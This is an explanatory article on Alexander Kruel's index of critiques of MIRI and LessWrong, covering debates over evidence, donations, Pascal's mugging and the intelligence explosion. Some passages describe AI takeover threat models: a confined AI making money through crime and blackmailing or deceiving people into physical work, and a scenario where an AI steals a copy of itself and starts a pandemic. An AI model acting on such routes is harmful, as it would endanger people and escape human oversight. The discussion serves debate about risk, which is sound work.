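# Alexander Kruel's index of critiques of MIRI, LessWrong and AI-risk arguments

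## What the index was and how it came about

Alexander Kruel's index was a page on his blog, kruel.co, that listed critical posts about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the internet forum LessWrong, and the argument that advanced AI could be disastrous for humanity. Kruel is a German blogger who wrote on LessWrong under the name XiXiDu. He published the index in the summer of 2012 and renamed it as the dispute went on. In 2014 he took down or rewrote many of his posts on the subject.

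### The institute and the forum

MIRI is a non-profit research organisation that mainly worries that people will build a machine far more capable than themselves, with goals that are bad for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later shortened to the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the name MIRI and the sale of the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a separate organisation, both date from 2013 or later.

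The founders originally planned to build the machine themselves. In its tax filing for 2000, which RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* quotes, the institute said its purpose was to "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence". "Friendly AI" was a technical term for a superintelligent machine whose goals are good for people. By 2012 the emphasis had moved from creating such a machine to reducing the risk from an unfriendly one.

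From 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded the site in March 2009 and used those older posts as its first material. The essays, known as the Sequences, are very long and cover rationality, quantum physics and AI, among many other subjects. The institute owns the forum's domain, according to LessWrong's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, and it found recruits and donors there. Objections to the forum's way of thinking therefore tended to apply to the institute as well, which is presumably why Kruel put both names in his title.

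Around 2010 the institute's public position was that superhuman AI would be a catastrophe unless somebody first worked out how to make it Friendly. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel named this the "Scary Idea" in an essay in autumn 2010, but was not persuaded by it. The institute's supporters concluded from it that a donation there would do an unusual amount of good, because hardly anyone else was working on the problem. One of them, a LessWrong user with the name Rain, reported paying for more than 3 percent of the institute's operating costs that year on an upper-middle-class income. The institute was so small at the time that a few forum readers mattered a good deal to it. Rain also thought it "very likely" that the institute would fail, but gave anyway because no other group came close.

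### From donor to critic

Kruel was one of those donors. His blog dated from 2001, and Kruel (2014) wrote in *Breaking the vicious cycle* that for a few years it mentioned the institute favourably. He brought up his donations almost in passing, in the comments under his LessWrong post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). In the post, he asked supporters what evidence they had for their estimates of the danger.

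The post was up by 17 August 2010, when other LessWrong posts were linking to it, and had more than 500 comments by the following January. Kruel wasn't yet writing as an opponent. He told Rain that he didn't want to discredit the institute, but to start a critical discussion on behalf of people who, like him, had no expertise. Rain replied that criticism from experts would be welcome too. Kruel agreed, and added that he had been "the only one around willing to start one". This is probably the closest he came to giving a motive for the index in writing, since someone who believes that no outsider is checking an organisation's claims has a reason to start collecting critiques of them.

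It is less clear why his questions turned into a long quarrel. In 2014 he traced it all to 2010, when he "encountered something I perceived to be wrong", but he declined to give specifics. The editors of RationalWiki, a wiki by sceptics who have little patience with LessWrong, offer an explanation. They describe a "knowledgeable critic" who at first accepted LessWrong's claims, then recoiled at how the site handled the affair known as Roko's basilisk.

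In July 2010 Roko, a prominent LessWrong contributor, wondered in a post whether a future Friendly AI might punish people who had understood how much donations mattered but had not given all they could. Some readers had nightmares about it. Yudkowsky condemned the post, arguing that publishing such ideas could give a superintelligence more reason to attempt blackmail. Four hours later he deleted it with all its comments, and then tried to keep the subject off the site. He later said that the threat would not work as Roko had described it, and Roko came to agree that the post should not be public.

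RationalWiki's article doesn't name the critic, but it quotes Yudkowsky's 2014 reply to Kruel, so it clearly means him. It gives no source for attributing his criticism to the basilisk affair, and the attribution may be wrong. The dates do fit, since Kruel's post followed Roko's by a few weeks, and in the comments Kruel regretted that Roko's posts "have been censored". (Rain corrected him: Yudkowsky had deleted one article, and Roko had deleted the rest.) But the text of Kruel's post, which he touched up in January 2011, discusses evidence and peer review and doesn't mention the basilisk, and he was still donating when he wrote it. It seems safe to say only that the affair soured him on the people in charge, and that his later arguments had other origins.

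Kruel's position hardened over the next two years. In 2010 he had been asking other donors to explain their reasons to him, but in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he told them to give elsewhere. He set out premises that would all have to be true for the institute to deserve a donation, and concluded that it was "likely to be a bad choice as a charity".

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. RationalWiki's editors describe it as the most popular post in LessWrong's history. Comments on it linked to Kruel's 2010 post. The index appeared about two months after Karnofsky's critique.

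### Dates, titles and contents

The index's web address included the date 17 July 2012, which is the best evidence for when Kruel first posted it. The first dated mention is from 4 August 2012, when he added a line to the end of his 2010 LessWrong post. The line pointed readers to "SIAI/lesswrong Critiques: Index" and described it as a list of "some of my critical posts".

The index's title changed at least once and very likely twice. "MIRI/LessWrong Critiques: Index" dates from 2013 at the earliest, because the name MIRI wasn't in use before then. The evidence for a further title, "AI Risk Critiques: Index", is indirect. Around 2015, a LessWrong reader posted a link to the index that ends in "ai-risk-critiques-index". Blogging software normally builds such an ending from the page's title, and this one matches neither of the earlier titles. It does fit Kruel's edits elsewhere on his blog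 at the end of 2014, when one reader complained that he was replacing "MIRI" and "Less Wrong" with the generic phrase "AI risk advocates". He probably renamed the index in the same round of edits, though the address doesn't show what heading appeared on the page itself.

No readable copy of the index has turned up, so the number of entries, the way Kruel grouped them and the share by other authors are all unknown. According to his note of August 2012, the list was then a selection of his own posts. He may have added other people's critiques later, which would fit a title about AI risk in general, but that is a guess. Kruel named archive.org, which stores old versions of websites, as the place to check what his blog used to contain, so a search for the original text should probably start there.

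No single entry is certain either. These posts are the likeliest candidates, because Kruel wrote them, they are critical, and other people cited or listed them:

- *Why I am skeptical of risks from AI*, which he posted on his blog on 21 July 2011. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections by a computer scientist who rejects most of them, recommends it as further reading.
- *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a LessWrong post. An intelligence explosion is the hypothetical process in which a machine able to improve its own design quickly becomes far more capable than people. The title asks whether many separate routes lead there, or whether a whole series of assumptions has to hold.
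- *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which applies the same question to donations.
- *Four arguments against AI risks*, a blog post of 11 July 2013, which Yampolskiy quotes. It could have been on the list only if Kruel kept adding to it.

The 2010 post is also an obvious candidate, though Kruel may have thought it too weak to include. As early as January 2011, he called it outdated and said he could do much better.

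### LessWrong's own list of criticism

LessWrong's users also kept a list. It began as a page on the forum's wiki titled "Criticism of the sequences", and its founding rules can still be read in a revision history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. The stated purpose was to let readers "hear both sides of the debate" before making up their minds. Anyone could add a link. The editors asked for marginal cases and criticism that didn't seem well thought out, with any direct responses placed next to the criticism. They told contributors that they could add things they hadn't read, so a listing didn't mean that anyone thought the piece was good. One editor suggested sorting the links by persuasiveness, which would have helped, but the final version has no visible ranking.

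In practice, people applied stricter standards than the rules required. The page's creator asked LessWrong readers for more links to "intelligent disagreement". One commenter offered two posts, and another user promptly called one fallacious and the other overwhelmingly weak. The commenter who offered the posts was probably Kruel, since he mentioned drafting a blog post on everything that had to be true for the institute to be the best charity.

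The wiki page included his work anyway. Its final version, titled *Perspectives on intelligence explosion*, has fourteen entries under "Criticism" and nine under "Debate". One of the fourteen is a general pointer to Kruel's writing, which it says "is generally critical", and at least two more are individual posts of his. The others include Karnofsky's critique and Goertzel's essay. The debates include the long 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how fast a machine could improve itself, and an interview by John Baez, who found the dangers plausible but would not give up environmentalism for them. Readers with only a list of Kruel's own posts would have encountered these people only through his writing.

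A list by one author has a different bias. It repeats the few worries that keep bothering the author, in new wording, and leaves out objections that never occurred to them. Nobody else can add a reply or point out that an entry has already been answered. But the entries belong to one line of thought, so a reader can follow how the argument develops from post to post, which is hard to do with twenty-three links by people who were mostly not talking to each other.

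The open list was supposed to cover replies better. The LessWrong Wiki editors linked four responses to Karnofsky's critique but none to Kruel's entries, even though Yudkowsky had answered Kruel's 2010 post nearly point by point in the comments. Perhaps replies deep in a comment thread are a nuisance to link, or perhaps no volunteer felt like doing it, and an open list has no one responsible for filling such gaps.

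Awkwardly, the page was also run, broadly, by the people it criticised. They don't seem to have kept hostile material out, but the scope shrank over time from the Sequences as a whole to whether AI might improve itself very quickly and how much Friendly AI matters. Complaints about Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics, for example, no longer clearly belonged there. "Perspectives" replaced "criticism" in the title. Objections to the community and its culture had their own page, the LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement*, where the editors briefly described the basilisk. They said the idea could trouble only readers who already held certain assumptions that almost nobody outside LessWrong shared. Kruel could put anything he liked under one heading on his own blog, and the joint title of 2012 suggests that he saw the institute's arguments and the forum's habits as a single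 subject.

Neither list stayed current. Kruel cut back his own material in 2014, and the wiki's editors eventually added a line at the top of their page directing readers to a newer discussion thread. In August 2022 AI Impacts tried again with a formal bibliography, *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022), which had a warning at the top that it was incomplete.

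## Objections about evidence, expert opinion and donations

Kruel's basic complaint in 2010 was that an argument can be completely consistent and still have nothing to do with the world. He could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong, but it brought to mind the phrase "a castle in the air" because he couldn't tell whether it was based on observation or only on itself.

His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. He was willing to grant that it was the best interpretation of the physics, but he objected to people drawing further conclusions from it, because each further step without new evidence adds to what he called a debt. Superhuman AI seemed to him a similar speculation, reasonable enough but too weak to support a movement that asked people for money.

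Yudkowsky replied that the case for many-worlds was extremely solid, and that Kruel would see this if he read the essays on it. Even if that's true, it doesn't help anyone decide about AI. Yudkowsky's reply about AI itself was better. He said his main claims were "antipredictions", meaning they sound bold only because the listener started with an oddly narrow expectation. He argued that few possible minds would think at human speed, and few would want what people want. The positive case is therefore short, and he wrote the long essays to answer bad counterarguments.

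One reader objected that these claims were antipredictions only relative to the humanlike robots of science fiction. The objection seems fair. Engineers build particular minds for particular jobs rather than drawing them at random from the set of all possible minds, and how far that narrows the range is an empirical question.

Others tried to give Kruel the sort of evidence he wanted. The user gwern pointed to the chess program Rybka, whose rating of 3265 was well above Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851, and to a circuit designed by simulated evolution that needed parts connected to nothing. Kruel said this was closer to what he wanted than anything others had offered, but he didn't think chess showed that a machine could overpower people at anything else. Another reader pointed out that nobody sane would run the decisive experiment, so people had to rely partly on argument.

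### What a donor should do with an unknown probability

Kruel also wanted to see the data behind supporters' estimates. He couldn't find any, and supporters seemed to be basing one estimate on another. Yudkowsky replied that, by a rule from economics, donors should multiply the good each option would do by the chance that the claims behind it are true, then give everything to the option that does the most good per extra dollar. Under this rule, only a donor rich enough to use up the best opportunity should split the money.

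Kruel accepted the rule. He said that with enough food for only ten babies out of a hundred, nobody would divide it into a hundred useless portions, but he worried that the babies might be puppets. A rule for discounting by probability is little use to a donor who has no idea what the probability is. Elsewhere in the comments, Rain described a private method of weighing such things that amounted to "the longest view wins". Kruel wanted Yudkowsky to provide the formulas, the variables, and an example of how somebody already convinced, preferably at the institute, had used them to decide.

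The institute had rather invited the question with its fundraising appeal that December, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, which addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the most expected benefit to humanity per dollar. An organisation that asks for money on those terms should be able to show at least a rough calculation.

Kruel complained that no outsider had reviewed the work. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, later announced in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* that a chapter he had written with Anna Salamon was under peer review for a volume from the academic publisher Springer. That answers the complaint only in its literal form, because referees for a collection like this can check an argument's clarity and logic but not estimates that nobody has written down.

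Kruel also asked why, if the danger was so clear, people who ought to have been alarmed weren't using all their influence to warn everyone, or giving the institute everything they had. He named Robin Hanson, the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, among others.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments dealt mainly with Charles Stross, a science-fiction writer also mentioned in the discussion. He said that anyone who had done the reading would notice that Stross was not at the institute's level. A commenter said Yudkowsky had answered the weakest point, and cited Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, who reportedly thought that attempts at general AI should wait for another couple of decades of progress. Yudkowsky still wanted to know first whether Kruel had read the essays.

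Kruel had not read most of the posts. In the 2012 discussion of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he guessed that he had read about thirty, and said he hadn't found any flaws in them but felt that there were huge ones. The reader who had asked him wasn't sure whether he was like an atheist, who can reject theology without mastering centuries of it, or like someone who corrects a neurosurgeon without ever having opened a medical book. This gap in his reading probably matters a good deal for most of his arguments. It matters less for his question about Hanson and Minsky, which a sensible person would ask if they couldn't judge the technical arguments themselves.

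### Multiplying the premises

One sceptical reader of the 2010 post asked Yudkowsky whether each link in his long chain of reasoning was so probable that all of them together were nearly certain. The same reader suggested that the argument might instead be a web, which can lose a few strands and still hold. Yudkowsky made a roughly similar point when he said that the positive arguments were simple and only the rebuttals were long.

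Suppose a conclusion needs five independent premises, each with a probability of 0.8. The chance that all five are true is about 0.33. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.03. So someone can think each premise is more likely true than not and still have good reason to reject the conclusion.

*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* is Kruel's fullest attempt to apply this. He listed nine premises in two groups:

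- For an intelligence explosion, very fast self-improvement has to be logically possible (P1), physically possible (P2) and economically feasible (P3). It has to be what happens by default once somebody builds a general AI (P4), and people have to develop that AI quickly (P5).
- For the institute to deserve a donation, it has to be able to solve Friendly AI (P6), without making AI more dangerous (P7) or making some fate worse than extinction more likely (P8). It also has to make sense to give now (P9).

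He wrote the first probability as P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5), where ∧ means "and", and treated the second group the same way. He didn't put numbers on the premises, but he gave one useful comparison under P6. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60 percent chance of wiping everyone out and some other danger has a 10 percent chance. A donor still does more good by working on the other danger if Friendly AI is less than a sixth as likely to be solved. This is a good argument, and it works even for people who are very worried about AI.

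The list is flawed because its premises overlap. Whatever is economically feasible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, so P3 already contains P1 and P2. If P3 has a probability of 0.8, then so do all three together. The list therefore has only three separate premises, and multiplying 0.8 for each gives about 0.51, instead of the 0.33 that five would give. Kruel's notation allows for this, since it stands for the joint probability and doesn't imply multiplying 0.8 five times, but a reader who sees five premises will probably treat them as separate.

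Premises can also be correlated more loosely. One commenter thought that P5 and P9 were linked, because how soon AI arrives affects whether now is the time to give. In the extreme case, where five premises with a probability of 0.8 each are either all true or all false, the probability that all five are true is 0.8. The same commenter objected to P7 and P8 because a charity may increase some risks and still be worth funding if it reduces others by more. Kruel replied that he had written the post quickly and planned to improve it.

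The institute answered that the danger is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough. Muehlhauser's draft said that an intelligence explosion "can come about through many different paths", like the evolution of eyes. If three independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 0.3, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. So the chance of disaster is about 0.66, although each route on its own is unlikely.

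Kruel answered this in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* with the example of a shopper called Mary. Mary will buy something if she is hungry or thirsty or needs a coffee machine, so a purchase sounds very likely. But she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. In the same way, he thought, all three routes to an AI disaster depend on the assumption that a machine can improve itself explosively. If that assumption has a probability of 0.5, the 0.66 falls to 0.33.

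This is the strongest part of his case, but it depends on his assumption that a catastrophe would require an intelligence explosion. Rain thought it would require only something smarter than people. If a slower route is also dangerous, a low probability for P1 to P5 limits the chance of an explosion much more than the chance of a catastrophe.

A commenter also pointed out that logicians can rewrite any such claim as a list of "ors" or a list of "ands", so the label doesn't settle the dispute. Karnofsky had admitted something similar in 2011, when he told Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the institute, that people can rephrase any prediction to sound like an endless series of conditions. He still thought the institute's scenario needed a lot of questionable things to be true. The two sides have to argue about the particular premises and how they depend on one another, because the list's total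 mostly reflects choices made when writing it.

### Pascal's mugging

A supporter could accept a very low total and still say that the stakes make up for it. Kruel thought this led straight to Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky had named. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10^30 people if you refuse. If you think there is a one in 10^20 chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths from refusing is 10^10, which is more people than there are on Earth. If you lower your estimate, the stranger can just name a bigger number.

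Charity arguments can fall into the same pattern without involving magic. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* includes a dialogue in which one speaker has a model on which some course of action is 10^10 times as cost-effective as the best health programmes in poor countries. The other speaker doesn't believe the model, and the first replies that surely it has at least a one in 100,000 chance of being right. On those figures, the action's expected cost-effectiveness is still 100,000 times that of the health programmes, so the sceptic seems to lose the argument by granting the model even a small chance.

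Kruel responded in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* that he would keep using expected values but would refuse to take extraordinary actions based on them until somebody had sorted out the theory. He conceded that the cutoff would be arbitrary. Yudkowsky didn't want to pay the mugger either, and had written that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the five dollars. But he told Kruel that anyone who rejects a conclusion ought to be able to say which premise or step is wrong. Kruel admitted that he couldn't. Another reader defended him by arguing that most people can't find the error in a design for a perpetual motion machine but are still right that it won't work.

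Other proposed solutions are more principled. One commenter suggested capping how bad any outcome can count as being, so that a tiny probability times the maximum is still tiny. The reply was that you might be wrong about where your cap is, and the mugger can exploit that doubt too. Another proposal was to let the probability fall at least as fast as the threat grows. If doubling the number of victims at least halves the probability you assign to the story, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating.

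The institute's case, as Yudkowsky made it, didn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance of extinction by the enormous harm it would do. He has repeatedly rejected such arguments and has said that the chance is large. Kruel didn't really dispute that the chance is large. In the same discussion, in a post about Pascal's mugging, he agreed that the probability of badly done AI wiping out humanity was at least 20 percent. A commenter on his earlier post had pointed out that a 20 percent chance isn't a Pascal's mugging.

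If the argument involves tiny probabilities, they concern whether a donation would help. If the danger is 20 percent and an institute has a one in a thousand chance of averting it, the combined probability is one in 5,000, which is small but well within the range that people insure against. It would have to be many orders of magnitude smaller to resemble the mugger's threat. Some supporters did rely on probabilities that small. Karnofsky complained that people had told him the project was worthwhile even at an "infinitesimal probability of success", and he was right to reject that argument.

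### Asking the researchers

To his credit, Kruel asked informed people what they thought. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the interviews, which ran from 2011 to 2013. More than thirty people took part. Most were AI researchers, including Jürgen Schmidhuber and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier also answered. The answers can't be used to estimate what percentage of the field held a given view, because Kruel had no sampling method. He wrote to people with a reputation, people he found by searching for technical terms, and people LessWrong readers suggested.

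The final version had six questions. Kruel asked by what years there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He asked how much harder it would be to build something substantially better, and whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at research. He also asked how likely a roughly human-level AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, how important it was to study the risks of AI beforehand, and how likely human extinction was within a century if somebody built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe.

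The answers varied widely. Richard Loosemore gave even odds of human-level AI by 2020, and Kevin Korb by 2200. Peter Gacs put the risk of extinction near 1 percent. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Paul Cohen put it near zero, and J. Storrs Hall called it "unlikely but not inconceivable". Pei Wang wouldn't give a figure because he didn't think "probability" had its mathematical meaning there. Michael Dyer was certain that people would lose their dominance to machines, and thought human survival would then depend on whether the machines wanted to keep some people.

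Besides answering "near zero", Cohen said he was quite sure that a machine able to read and understand what it read would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months, but he thought such a machine was far out of reach. So at least one expert was unworried because of the timing, even though he accepted something close to the intelligence explosion. In 2010, Kruel treated a lack of alarm as a sign that informed people had examined the institute's reasoning and found it unconvincing, but that would be a misreading in Cohen's case.

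LessWrong readers complained that the questions misrepresented the claims. One said that Kruel didn't understand the institute's arguments and was sending busy people a cranky-looking list of absurdities. The most specific complaint was about the phrase "provably friendly". Wang answered that nobody had asked the Wright brothers for a provably safe aeroplane, and Hall compared asking for such a proof to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the child would never sin. Both were good answers to a demand for certainty, but neither settled how large the danger was.

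Kruel dropped the phrase from that question and instead asked how important research into the risks was, though a version of the phrase survived in the question about extinction. He also changed "human-level" after a reader objected that machine abilities would be uneven, and added the hundred-year limit when Korb pointed out that extinction is certain eventually. The edit history of *Interview series on risks from AI* contains someone's description of the project as "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out". Kruel replied on its discussion page that he had twice asked LessWrong to improve the questions and had changed them both times. The early wording did invite dismissive answers, but the critics had a chance to improve it.

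Later surveys are much better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median probability they gave for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was between 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Most of the researchers Grace's team contacted didn't reply, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting it. Still, critics could no longer say that informed people outside Yudkowsky's circle saw nothing to worry about.

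*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* warns readers against deferring too much to Yudkowsky, whom it describes as putting the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at virtually 100 percent. Deferring to other experts doesn't necessarily help. AI Impacts interviewed researchers about the strength of the evidence for AI risk, but all of them were already concerned about it and worked on it at least part of the time. The organisation acknowledged that this gave the researchers an incentive to see the evidence as strong.

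### Karnofsky's change of mind

Kruel found the mathematics of comparing charities too hard and was glad to leave it to Karnofsky. Karnofsky's critique of May 2012 shared Kruel's main point, that the institute's scenario required far more separate claims to all be true than it seemed to. Karnofsky also argued that an AI with a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous, and that the institute had neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool that gives advice but doesn't act. He thought the institute had few impressive endorsements and had achieved little with its money, and he advised against donating.

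The institute responded more favorably to Karnofsky's criticism than to Kruel's, presumably partly because Karnofsky advised people on where to give large sums. Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism of how the institute was run and described what he was doing to address it. Yudkowsky replied separately about tool AI, arguing that it was a less obvious and less safe alternative than Karnofsky supposed.

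By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, and had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the subject. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year and another $3.75 million in 2017.

Karnofsky's change of mind was a win for Yudkowsky on the importance of the problem, but the 2016 grant came with strong reservations about MIRI's research. Karnofsky had moved a long way on whether AI was dangerous and less far on whether MIRI could do anything about it. Kruel was right to separate these two questions in his list, though many readers on both sides confused them.

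### Whether anything could count against the theory

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, raised the complaint about evidence again in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book consists largely of parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. It also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares protect their theory from refutation by not accepting good behaviour by existing AI models as a reason to expect good behaviour later.

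Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered in the book that an end point can be easy to predict even when the path isn't. Nobody can say where each molecule in a glass of hot water will go, but an ice cube in it will melt. People know this because they have often watched ice melt, so the comparison assumes the kind of track record that the critics say is missing.

A better defence is that parts of the theory can be proved wrong long before the outcome it predicts. Researchers can test whether a model that behaves well in training also does so in unfamiliar situations, and whether it acts differently when it seems to be unobserved. Kruel's demand for data is much more reasonable now than it was in 2010, when there was hardly anything to run such tests on and nobody could have had some of the data he wanted.

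Under a rule LessWrong calls conservation of expected evidence, if one result would make a theory more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. One reader applied this rule when Kruel's interviews came out, objecting that people could find either the researchers' alarm or their reassurance depressing, but not both. Likewise, if a scheming model would support Yudkowsky and Soares, a well-behaved one must count against them at least a little. The effect may be very small, because a model too weak to gain anything by misbehaving would look fine whether or not they are right. But somebody who is nearly certain of the outcome should be able to estimate its size, and Kruel was asking for that kind of number in 2010.

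## Objections about how a superintelligent machine would arise and behave

In the comments under his 2010 post, Kruel pressed supporters on what the dangerous machine was supposed to do. He doubted that a machine could make itself vastly more intelligent. He also couldn't see how it would hurt anyone from inside a computer, or why it would try to unless somebody had built it that way.

### The intelligence explosion

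The hypothesis depends on a feedback loop. People build a machine slightly better than themselves at designing AI, that machine designs an even better designer, and the cycle repeats. In the extreme version, a "hard takeoff", the process takes only weeks. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) gives the example of an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

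Kruel doubted that a machine could get growing returns from applying its intelligence to itself. "Recursion does not imply performance improvement", he wrote. He also thought that a machine which changed itself substantially might end up with different goals, as Gandhi would if he took a pill that made him want to hurt people. A sensible machine would refuse such a change. This difficulty is real, and the institute was working on it for Friendly AI, but it is only slightly reassuring, because a machine can get faster or add hardware without changing its goals.

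A reader called soreff supported Kruel's position with a better argument than Kruel's own, using the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If you run the compiler on its own code, it speeds up and can use the time saved to optimise a little harder on the next pass, but this doesn't lead to explosive improvement. Gwern replied that a compiler has to produce a program that does exactly the same thing as the original, which strictly limits the gains, whereas an AI designer can change the design.

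The disagreement is about how quickly the work needed for further improvement grows as a machine improves. Suppose that reaching level n takes n² units of work in total, and that a machine at level n does n units a month. Going from level 10 to level 11 takes 21 units, or about two months. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two months, so the machine keeps improving at a steady pace. If the total work rises with the cube of n instead, those two steps take about 33 and 303 months. If it rises only in proportion to n, the first step takes about three days and the second about seven hours. The feedback loop is present in all three cases, but it produces an explosion only in the last.

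The technologist Ramez Naam used such assumptions to argue that a runaway was very unlikely. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that Naam held computing power fixed. In the n² example, a machine at level 100 with ten times the hardware would take the next step in about six days.

Kruel had made a related point in 2010, when he asked whether a proof that P ≠ NP would limit an AI. P ≠ NP means, roughly, that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no fast general method of finding them. Gwern answers that a machine rarely needs the exact solution to the hardest version of a problem. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. By 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible. Chess and Go are also hard in the relevant sense, and computers beat everybody at both. An AI only needs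 better rules of thumb than people have, and small advantages can add up.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks rising difficulty will keep AI weak. It doesn't show that progress will be sudden, but gwern's essay doesn't depend on that, since a machine could become dangerous through steady progress.

In the comments on *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Muehlhauser quoted Kruel as also writing that "the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a tautology", and gave the line as an example of a deliberate straw man. It survives only in that quotation, so it's hard to know what Kruel meant. He may have been thinking of definitions on which a machine that beats people at every intellectual task must also beat them at designing machines. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take.

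According to *The Problem*, a recent statement of the case made by MIRI's supporters, AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to AI that substantially surpasses people in economic, scientific and military ability. This isn't a tautology, because the change might not be quick. Muehlhauser was right to complain, whether or not Kruel did it deliberately.

### AI research done by AI

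In 2010 AI helped so little with AI research that nobody could measure its contribution. METR, which evaluates AI models, now tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length was about an hour and was doubling about every seven months.

Most of the tasks are in software, as is much of the work of building AI, so Kruel was too pessimistic about whether machines could help improve machines. But longer tasks don't amount to an explosion, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, and the chip industry kept that up for decades.

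Even if the doubling time for task length shrank, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from AI's own work, because companies have also been spending far more on chips.

The tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up a project. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks done one after another, and AI does half of them instantly. The other half take as long as before, so the project goes at most twice as fast. The limit would be ten times as fast if AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, and a hundred times at 99 percent. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few kinds of task.

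How suddenly AI progresses determines whether people can learn from weaker machines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked before the break might fail after it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, objects that they don't explain clearly why the break should be so clean. They may be thinking of the jump from chimpanzees to people. In 2010, Kruel asked for evidence that a comparable jump beyond human intelligence was possible, but nobody gave him any that was specific to jumps.

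So far, AI models seem to have improved gradually over several years, and none has gone from the level of a cow to building rings around the sun in a month. That is some evidence against such a sudden jump, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do nearly all AI research, because no company has reached that point yet.

### From a computer to physical power

Kruel wrote in 2010 that he did not see how an "encapsulated AI" (one confined to its own computer) could be so dangerous without advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things from individual molecules). He granted that it might hack a bank account and order something over the internet, but asked how it was "going to make use of the things it orders".

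Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with the institute, answered that ordinary criminals already make money anonymously online and control millions of other people's computers. A machine could do the same, and could pay, blackmail or deceive people into doing its physical work. Over time there would also be more robots for it to use. Shulman admitted that any particular scenario would have improbable details, but said that this comes with asking for one. That seems right, since the improbability of one scenario doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

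Kruel said he knew these arguments and that they were one reason he donated. He still thought a purely artificial mind would be too alien to gather power without somebody noticing from its behaviour or code. He put the worst case from such a mind "on par with a local nuclear war". He worried more about a computer copy of a human brain, which could pretend to be friendly for a long time.

Later developments have weakened his reasons. Today's language models learn from human writing and imitate people fluently. Reading a model's code doesn't help much in predicting its behaviour either. As Kraus explains, perhaps 500 billion numbers determine that behaviour, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do.

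His objections about nanotechnology itself were stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares still include microscopic self-replicating factories in their story of an AI takeover, but only after the AI has stolen a copy of itself and started a pandemic. They argue that a superintelligence would need few experiments because it would learn so much from simulations and existing data. Kraus doubts that this would be easy, especially for a machine only moderately smarter than people. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that no laboratory was doing the relevant research and that none could start without years of preparatory chemistry.

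The factories may also have put some readers off the argument. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which considers AI risk worth taking seriously, observes that people often don't take it seriously because of "sci-fi" elements in the scenarios. Shulman's answer is better partly because it leaves out such elements.

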